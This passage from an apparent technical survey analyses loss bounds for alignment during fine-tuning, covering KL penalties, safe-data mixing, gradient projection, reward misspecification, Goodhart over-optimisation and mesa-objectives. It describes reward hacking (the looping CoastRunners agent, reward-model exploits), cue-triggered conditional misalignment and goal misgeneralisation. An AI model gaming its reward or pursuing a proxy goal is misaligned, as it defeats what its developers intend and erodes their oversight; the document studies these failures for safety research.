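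A shift of the optimum alone does not easily explain the failure in algebra. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 10,000, and both f and g are averages per token. At λ = 0.1, the penalised optimum still gives that token a probability of about 0.9, for either direction of the KL divergence. A model at that optimum should therefore solve many of these problems. Training may have stopped far from the optimum, or the code may have scaled the penalty differently.

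Feature distance had almost no effect on either general misalignment or the narrow task at any weight from 0.01 to 1. These weights were probably too small for the scale of this loss, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at larger weights.

Safe projection had a drawback similar to that of the KL penalty. At a strictness setting of 0.3, it reduced general misalignment to 5.8% and bad medical advice to 33.1%. At 0.5, it reduced them to 0.9% and 3.5%.

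Safe data barely affected what the model learned, but large amounts made its answers less coherent. With 50% extra data, general misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the share of incoherent general answers rose from 11% to 30%. Kaczér and colleagues reduced this incoherence by selecting examples to which the aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. They also removed refusals, which were common among these examples and made general answers less coherent. Selecting examples by this difference in probability widens the gap between g_general and g_narrow in the threshold formula for λ, so a smaller weight is enough.

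In a separate test, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without a safeguard, to 87.7% with a KL penalty and to 91.3% with 5% safe data.

### Trade-off curves with little safety data

Safe data did much worse in another comparison. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and gave each safeguard only about 300 examples of good behaviour. They varied the strength of each safeguard and plotted success on the narrow task against alignment on general questions.

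Simply mixing in the 300 examples slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight increased general alignment but worsened performance on the narrow task. Every method involved this trade-off. The two best trade-off curves came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer of a pair over another.

The KL penalty may have done better because its gradient is zero at the original model, so it penalizes change without causing any. Cross-entropy on answers from another source usually has a nonzero gradient there, so it moves the model towards that source's style. This explanation fits the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, in which adding more answers from the original model did not reduce coherence.

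The amount of safe data does not explain the disagreement over mixing, because 5% was only about 270 examples in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. However, those examples covered many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from a more diverse set.

In a second experiment, they trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, so the model learned to agree. It then also confirmed false claims about other subjects. The safety data were corrections to false claims about capital cities. Removing the part of the task gradient along the safety gradient gave the best balance, but the error bars were wide even with six runs per method.

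A toy experiment shows how narrow the protection can be. The researchers taught a model to colour points according to a trigger word, then trained it to reverse the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding training examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but on little else. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other categories.

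Mixing in benign data can also leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, at most 2.1% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But for models trained on 20% insecure code, adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, raised the rate to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

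A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. Coding cues could also trigger misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

In these cases g is low on the developer's chosen prompts, but the model has learned to behave differently on others. Dubiński and colleagues note that mixing still reduces misalignment overall, so it can be worth doing. But a low rate on standard questions does not show that the model has lost the general solution. Developers can look for it with Soligo and colleagues' scaling test or with prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

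### Projecting safety gradients away from capabilities

Safety training can also damage general abilities. Sun and colleagues address this with a version of gradient projection that protects several losses at once. The safety loss is the primary objective, and each protected ability has a reference loss.

The method computes the gradient of each reference loss on a small set of examples. It then removes the component of each safety gradient that lies in the span of these reference gradients. To first order, the remaining step does not change any reference loss. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions with this property, the projected one lowers the safety loss fastest.

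The guarantee covers only small steps and the chosen reference losses. Suppose the only reference loss is ½(x² + y²), and the model starts at (1, 0), where this loss is 0.5. After ten steps of length 0.1, each perpendicular to the current reference gradient, the loss is 0.55. If the method instead keeps using the gradient computed at the starting point, the model moves straight to (1, 1), where the loss is 1.

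The experiments show a similar effect. A Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, fell from 3.33% to 1.57% after safety training with DPO. Refreshing the reference gradients every five steps kept the score at 3.35%, but computing them only once left it at 1.50%.

The next table shows the tax after supervised safety training followed by DPO, on 10,000 safety examples. The last row measures resistance to harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every row.

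| Test | Llama 8B: before | Safety training | With projection | Qwen 7B: before | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Robustness | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

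Projection reduced the drop in instruction-following from 24 points to about 10 for Llama, and from 12 to less than 1 for Qwen. It also made Llama somewhat less safe and slightly increased Qwen's drop in general knowledge.

Sun and colleagues summarise ten tests by averaging the relative change in each. Projection raises this average from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. But SimpleQA, on which every model scores below 5%, accounts for about 7.5 points of Qwen's 8.8-point gain. For Llama, it accounts for more than the whole gain, because the other nine tests together lower the average. The individual scores are therefore better evidence than the average.

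Projection adds less training time than mixing in general data. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples.

### Curvature and the fourth power of training time

A training step can avoid the directions that matter for safety and still lead towards them later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for fine-tuning without a penalty.

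If the original model θ₀ matches the ideal answers exactly on the prompts that define alignment, the loss of alignment after fine-tuning is the KL divergence from θ₀ on those prompts. For a small parameter change Δ, this is about ½ΔᵀAΔ, where A is the Fisher matrix, the curvature of the divergence at θ₀. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation for refusals, so harm depends on both the curvature and how far fine-tuning moves the parameters along high-curvature directions.

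Let P be the projection onto the steepest directions of A, and let H now be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss f. The analysis requires three conditions at θ₀:

1. Nearly all the curvature of A lies in a few directions.
2. The fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along them, so ‖P∇f‖ is at most a small number ε.
3. The path nevertheless bends towards them, with ‖A^(1/2)PH∇f‖ at least γ > 0.

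In the limit of very small steps, the change in the parameters after time t is

Δ ≈ −t∇f + (t²/2)H∇f.

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second does, and its curvature-weighted length is at least γt²/2. The quadratic formula then gives a loss of alignment of at least about γ²t⁴/8. For example, take f = −y − xy, start at the origin and let the loss of alignment be ½x². The path first moves along y, but x grows like t²/2, so the loss of alignment grows like t⁴/8 and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

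However, the three conditions do not guarantee this harm, because the quadratic formula has an error of order t³, which for small t can be larger than the t⁴ term. For example, let r be the distance from the origin, start at (1, 0), and let the loss of alignment be ½(r − 1)². Let f be minus the angle around the origin, so that fine-tuning moves the model along the circle r = 1. The sensitive direction at the start is x, and x changes by about −t²/2. All three conditions hold with γ = 1, yet the loss of alignment stays at zero.

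In this example, the sensitive direction rotates along the circle and cancels the effect, contrary to Springer and colleagues' statement that such rotation changes their result only by constant factors and smaller terms. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further condition that excludes such cancellation.

Even with that condition, the law would describe only the start of training, for an unspecified length of time and with exact gradients. Under the law, harm still grows more slowly at first if the initial gradient avoids sensitive directions. If the gradient points along them, harm grows like t², which is much larger than t⁴ for small t.

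Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth power in their experiments. For two small models, they found that a few directions dominate the curvature, as the first condition requires. They then measured how much each fine-tuning update overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the parameters, the overlap mostly separated datasets that made the model harmful from those that did not. With low-rank adapters, they found no clear relation. They did not calculate the bending term in the third condition because it requires too much computation.

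Springer and colleagues conclude that harm is structurally inevitable under their conditions, but some of their results are milder. After training with low-rank adapters on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, a Llama model scored 1.10 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before training.

They also argue that projection is only a temporary defence, but their theorem concerns training without it. If a developer removes the same directions from every training step, the model never moves along them, but other directions that were safe at the start can become sensitive later and lead to harm. Regularly updating the projection addresses this, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.

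A KL penalty limits the harm without tracking any directions, because the earlier bound on the auxiliary loss has a counterpart that holds throughout training. Let g be the KL divergence from the original model on the prompts that define alignment, so g is zero at the start. If training never raises the mixed loss, then at every later point θ_t

g(θ_t) ≤ [f(θ₀) − f(θ_t)]/λ.

If fine-tuning lowers f by 0.5 and λ = 5, the average divergence is at most 0.1, however long training lasts. The bound covers only the average over the penalised prompts. In the experiments on greatest common divisors, the model kept agreeing with wrong answers to those problems when the corrections were about capital cities, and stopped only when the corrections were about greatest common divisors.

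## What the bounds say about misspecified objectives

A misspecified objective also contains an extra term, but unlike the auxiliary losses discussed so far, nobody chose it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recalls an agent that played the racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for reaching checkpoints, and it learned to loop endlessly to collect those rewards.

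Let u(θ) be the loss that designers want to minimise and F(θ) the loss they train on. Call the difference the error, e(θ) = F(θ) − u(θ). Then

F(θ) = u(θ) + e(θ),

which is a mixed loss with u as the primary loss, e as the auxiliary loss and a weight of 1. If θ_u minimises u and θ_F minimises F, the value bound gives

u(θ_F) − u(θ_u) ≤ e(θ_u) − e(θ_F) ≤ max e − min e.

The designers therefore lose at most the range of e. If F is within ε of u at every parameter setting, they lose at most 2ε.

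The range of the error F − u can greatly overstate the harm from minimizing F instead of u. If F = 100u, the error is 99u and may have a huge range, yet F and u have the same minimizers. Multiplying F by a positive constant never changes its minimizers, so the bound can use whichever multiple of F gives the error the smallest range.

The curvature and PŁ bounds also carry over, with ∇e in place of λ∇g. They require the slope of e at only one setting, but they also require u to curve upwards or satisfy the PŁ condition. Nobody has checked either condition for a loss that expresses what people want.

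A developer who adds an auxiliary loss can measure it and lower its weight, but can't do either with the error e. If developers could compute e, they could subtract it from the objective.

### Small average error, large range

Suppose the true loss for a language model's answer to a request is 0 if the answer is good and 1 if it is bad. Half of the original model's answers are good, and nearly all the rest are ordinary bad ones. But one answer in a million is an exploit, a bad answer for which the reward model underestimates the loss by 3. The error is −3 for exploits and 0 for all other answers.

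On the original model's answers, the average size of the error is 0.000003, and a test on 10,000 of them would contain no exploit 99% of the time. The range of e is still 3. An exploit has a training loss of 1 − 3 = −2, compared with 0 for a good answer, so the policy that minimises the training loss always gives exploits and has a true loss of 1, the worst possible.

Average error on the data limits the loss only if the trained model's answers resemble the data. If no answer is more than C times as likely under the trained model as in the data, the average size of the error under the trained model is at most C times the average on the data. In this example C is a million, so the bound is again 3. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, with an extra term for answers that exceed the ratio C or never occur in the data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features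 for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by its prediction error on the original model's answers.

An agent that acts over many steps can also magnify an error by returning to the state where the error occurs. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent must pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal goal, and then returns to the common state.

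Suppose M = 20 and the agent spends 100 steps on average in the common state before each trip. A full cycle earns 19 in 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers give the instrumental goal a reward of +1 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this reward, the agent earns 1 per step by staying there and 0.21 per step by completing full cycles. The true reward for staying there is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The error in that state is only a tenth of M, but it has a large effect because the agent can spend all its time there.

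Van Roy calls this mistake conflating reward with value, the return an agent can expect from a state onwards. Even slight conflation leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and trips are rare enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for rewards learned from human choices, when people judge states by their value. Van Roy gives the example of an agent trained on human preferences in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent stalled at the top of a ladder it needed to climb to reach a key. One remedy is to learn reward and value as separate functions.

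### Regret bounds from distances between rewards

Using the range bound in reinforcement learning requires a measure of how far a proxy reward is from the true one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why subtracting one reward from the other does not work well. Doubling a reward can change it a lot without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative differ only slightly but rank policies in opposite orders.

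Their STARC distances remove such differences before comparing two rewards:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that has the same effect on every comparison between policies. This removes potential-based shaping, along with changes to how a reward depends on the next state that leave its average for each state and action the same.
2. Divide each standard version by a measure of its size.
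3. Measure the distance between the results.

Let J₁ be the average return under the true reward and J₂ the return under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. The left-hand side is the regret, meaning the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂.

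The range bound gives the constant U for one version of the distance. Suppose each reward is divided by the range of its returns, and d is the largest remaining difference between the two rewards on any single move. With discount factor γ, the two returns of any policy differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so the difference has a range of at most 2d/(1 − γ). This gives U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for γ = 0.99. At that γ, the bound is informative only if d is below 0.005. This is less strict than it sounds, because a reward of 0.01 on every move adds up to a return of 1.

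Skalse and colleagues also prove that for every pair of rewards, there are two policies for which the regret is at least a constant times d. Up to constant factors, a small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

In experiments on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier distances. Estimates were less accurate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, though still below the 1.71 between a reward and its opposite. Calculating the distance also requires knowing the true reward, or at least being able to sample it.

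### Stopping when the proxy stops being reliable

A developer can also use a limit on the distance to decide when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure the angle between the true and proxy rewards, after removing differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here it means that optimising the proxy first raises the true return and later lowers it.

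The explanation is geometric, since maximising the average return is a linear program over the polytope of state and action shares described earlier. At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When training reaches a side of the polytope, it has to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true return.

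Suppose the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step is certain not to lower the true return if and only if the proxy return rises by at least sin θ times the proxy reward's length per unit of distance. Training should stop before the first step that fails this test. If the proxy return's rate of increase falls throughout training, stopping there gives the best guaranteed true return of any point on the path.

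For example, suppose a policy chooses among three actions. The true reward is 1 for the second action and 0 for the others. The proxy reward is slightly above 1 for the first action, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. After subtracting each reward vector's mean, the angle between them is about 60°. The table shows the path of steepest ascent from a uniform policy.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
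| Uniform | 0.33 |
| First and second actions equally often | 0.50 |
| Always the first action | 0 |

The proxy rises at its full rate until the policy stops taking the third action, and it hardly rises after that. Since sin 60° is 0.87, the rule stops training at the second row.

Karwowski and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy's true return falls below the best possible. For rewards of length 1, their bound is the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance travelled from the start. It holds while the path is straight but can fail once the path turns. In the example, after the rewards are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a length of 1, the true return of the policy in the last row is 1.22 below the best, while the bound is 1.01.

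The stopping rule was tested in grid worlds and other small environments. Without it, the true return dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

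### Proxies that pass a test and still lead to the worst outcome

A test that limits how often a proxy is wrong, but not by how much, does not bound the range of e. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such tests guarantee little. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly always drives human value towards its minimum.

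Their simplest case has finitely many states of the world, with values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it differs from human value in at most a fraction β of the states. If people value no state at exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is large enough to allow a single wrong state. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches:

| Outcome | Human value | Proxy value |
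|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but an agent that optimises it crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a test would have to rule out an error rate as low as one in a million. If people value some states at exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about each of those states, so the test can be less strict.

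A second theorem covers continuous worlds, where a proxy passes the test if it is within α of human value except on a set of states with probability below β. Some catastrophic proxy passes however small α and β are. One example equals human value except for a spike at the point where human value is lowest, with the spike narrow enough to have probability below β. If the proxy had to be within α everywhere, the range bound would limit the loss to 2α.

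Cross and colleagues note that such a proxy is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict. The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but it does not show that training is likely to find one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy.

The bounds are a reason to limit optimisation, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of actions. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. In the exploit example with q = 0.01, the model gives an exploit once in 10,000 answers and a good answer otherwise, so its true loss is 0.0001 instead of 1.

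### Heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties

A KL penalty discourages a model from making rare answers common, but it can fail if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the original model's reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

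The policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10. The original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the other case.

| t | Probability given to rewards above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
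| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, policies close to the original can earn arbitrarily high reward, so the penalised reward has no upper limit at any weight λ. If the true utility is light-tailed, it hardly changes under these policies, and nearly all the extra reward comes from errors. Kwa and colleagues do not predict that training will find these policies. They think training will more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case true utility could grow too.

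They also prove that utility grows without limit as λ shrinks if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. This is because the closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of an answer with utility V and error X by exp((V + X)/λ), which is exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). If V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. For instance, if V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average at the optimum is 1/λ, however large the variance of a normally distributed error. The tails must be thin enough for the optimum to exist at each λ, as they are for normal distributions.

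Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for average ones. Selecting only answers with extremely high rewards then yields average answers, because noise can raise their rewards above those of the best answers.

The rewards that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. This is evidence against heavy tails in that model, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences.

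A reward with upper and lower limits can't have heavy tails, but it still allows the exploit example, where the error is at most 3 and always comes with a bad answer.

### Over-optimisation

At the KL-penalised optimum, the exploit example shows the rise and fall that Goodhart's law predicts. Lowering λ means optimising harder.

| λ | Share of exploits | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
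| 1 | 0.001% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 55% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1.00 |

At λ = 0.25 the model is almost always right, but a modest further reduction in λ makes it worse than the original. This decline doesn't show in the training loss, which falls steadily down the table.

Researchers have measured a similar curve in language models. Karwowski and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a "gold standard" reward replaced human judgement and a second reward model learned to imitate it. Training against the second model first raised the gold-standard score and then lowered it, and the decline was milder with larger reward models and more data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on true quality, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have caused a decline.

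More recent work attributes over-optimisation to a mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers it later scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original model's answers does not converge to the best one for the updated model, even with unlimited data. The paper proposes retraining the reward model during training, giving more weight to answers that the current model has become more likely to produce. Retraining after every few updates significantly outperformed standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

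This correction needs no new human judgements, but it does need the probability that the original model gave to each answer. It also cannot reveal an error that is absent from the data. A dataset of 10,000 answers from the exploit example would probably include no exploits, so reweighting it would not reveal any.

### Whether a safety term repairs the objective

Suppose developers suspect that F is wrong and add a safety term s with weight λ. The training loss is now u + e + λs, and minimizing it leaves u above its own minimum by at most the range of the combined error, e + λs. If the combined error is constant, the safety term corrects the objective completely. Most safety terms do not match the error that exactly, but a term still helps whenever it moves the minimum closer to that of u.

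For example, let u = ½(x² + y²) and e = −x. The true minimum is at the origin, but training ends at x = 1, with a true loss of 0.5. A safety term s = x cancels the error at λ = 1. If the safety term is s = x + y instead, it pushes against the error but also pushes y away from zero:

| λ | End of training (x, y) | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
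| 2 | (−1, −2) | 2.5 |

At best, this term halves the loss. No weight brings training back to the origin, because the gradient of s there is not directly opposite to the gradient of e. Increasing λ beyond 0.5 makes the result worse again, even though s keeps falling.

A proxy can also fail when it includes a term for everything people care about. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute people value but may weigh the attributes differently. Optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can be improved without worsening another. If some point on the frontier has low human value, some proxy of this kind leads there. In their example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction can still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

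The human value lost by optimising a proxy depends on the shape of the frontier. For example, if human value is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and the attributes a and b must lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, optimising the proxy achieves 80% of the highest possible human value. The point on the frontier where a is zero and b is 1 achieves 45%.

Stronger optimisation can also undo a safety term that works at first. Suppose developers of the model in the exploit example add a detector that catches 99% of exploits, with a penalty of 5 for each one caught. The exploits it misses make up one answer in a hundred million. Exploits become as common as good answers when the KL weight falls to 0.15 without the detector, or to 0.11 with it. The detector gives protection at a fixed KL weight, but lowering that weight by about a quarter cancels it.

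A model can become misaligned again if training continues without the safety term. This happened when Soligo and colleagues removed a KL penalty and trained their model further.

### From a loss to a model's goals

The bounds so far apply to a model's losses, not to any objective the model itself may optimize. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained network might search for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They call this the mesa-objective, and the training loss or reward the base objective. Training selects the network for its performance on the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly.

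In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a post based on the same work, adds that even informative training data may not distinguish between two objectives. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, an agent that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can.

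Despite this argument, the value bound still holds for the training mazes, because it depends only on losses and not on how a network computes its actions. It does not by itself extend to new mazes. If the loss is non-negative and every kind of maze is at most C times as common in use as in training, the average loss in use is at most C times the training loss. Blue doors never appeared in training, so no finite C exists. One can still let u be the loss in use and include the difference between the two losses in e, but e then has the largest possible range.

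It is unclear how often networks develop such internal objectives. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous ones, and that researchers understood very poorly the conditions under which they arise. The bound fails on new inputs either way, because a network with no internal objective can also behave badly on them.

Training can reduce the problem by including situations that separate the intended goal from its proxies, but if these are rare, they barely affect the average loss. Suppose one maze in a thousand has a blue door, and the agent that seeks red things fails there with a loss of 1. Its average loss is only 0.001, but its worst-case regret is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can be nearly optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal in this way, while one that nearly minimises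 its worst-case regret cannot. The guarantee requires training to include mazes that separate the goal from its proxies and to come close to the worst-case optimum.

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, so it need not become a goal of the trained agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If every completed task in training earned a reward, training would not distinguish such an agent from one whose only goal is to complete tasks. The essay's claims cover model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO.

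One reply is that reward and the intended objective often diverge during training. Where they do, an agent that picks actions for their reward scores higher, and gradient descent reinforces whatever scores higher. This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards seeking reward, but only through behaviour the agent tries. If exploits stay as rare as they were at first, the model in the exploit example has only about a 10% chance of giving even one in 100,000 training answers. A run without exploits could end with a true loss near 0 and still be far from the minimum of its training loss.

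The value bound holds whether or not the agent wants reward, provided it includes the gap ε between the final training loss and the lowest possible one. In the run where the agent never finds the exploit, ε is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 2, although the actual loss is near 0. Over-optimisation doesn't require an agent that wants reward either, because once the model happens to produce an exploit, training makes exploits more likely.

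Maier and colleagues argue that trained models almost never fully satisfy their objective. They divide the shortfall on fresh data into three parts, due to the network's limited capacity, limited data and imperfect optimisation. The optimisation part can be negative, because stopping early sometimes lowers the loss on fresh data, although they state that none of the parts can be. The total cannot be negative. The value bound with ε allows for this shortfall if F is the loss on fresh data and ε is the total. Bounds that require an exact minimum or a stationary point do not hold without a similar correction. The argument also does not establish how large ε is, and a model that misses its objective by a tiny amount may behave almost exactly as intended.

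They also argue that developers can't know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They rely on theorems in which the outcome depends on whether errors have heavier tails than the true goal, and they acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. If the range of e is finite, the true loss cannot grow without limit, but it can still be large enough to be disastrous.

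Stopping optimisation early increases ε, which weakens the value bound. But it can also keep the model's answers close to the data, which lowers C and makes the average error on the data more informative. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true return never fell below an earlier peak, so stopping early could only reduce it.
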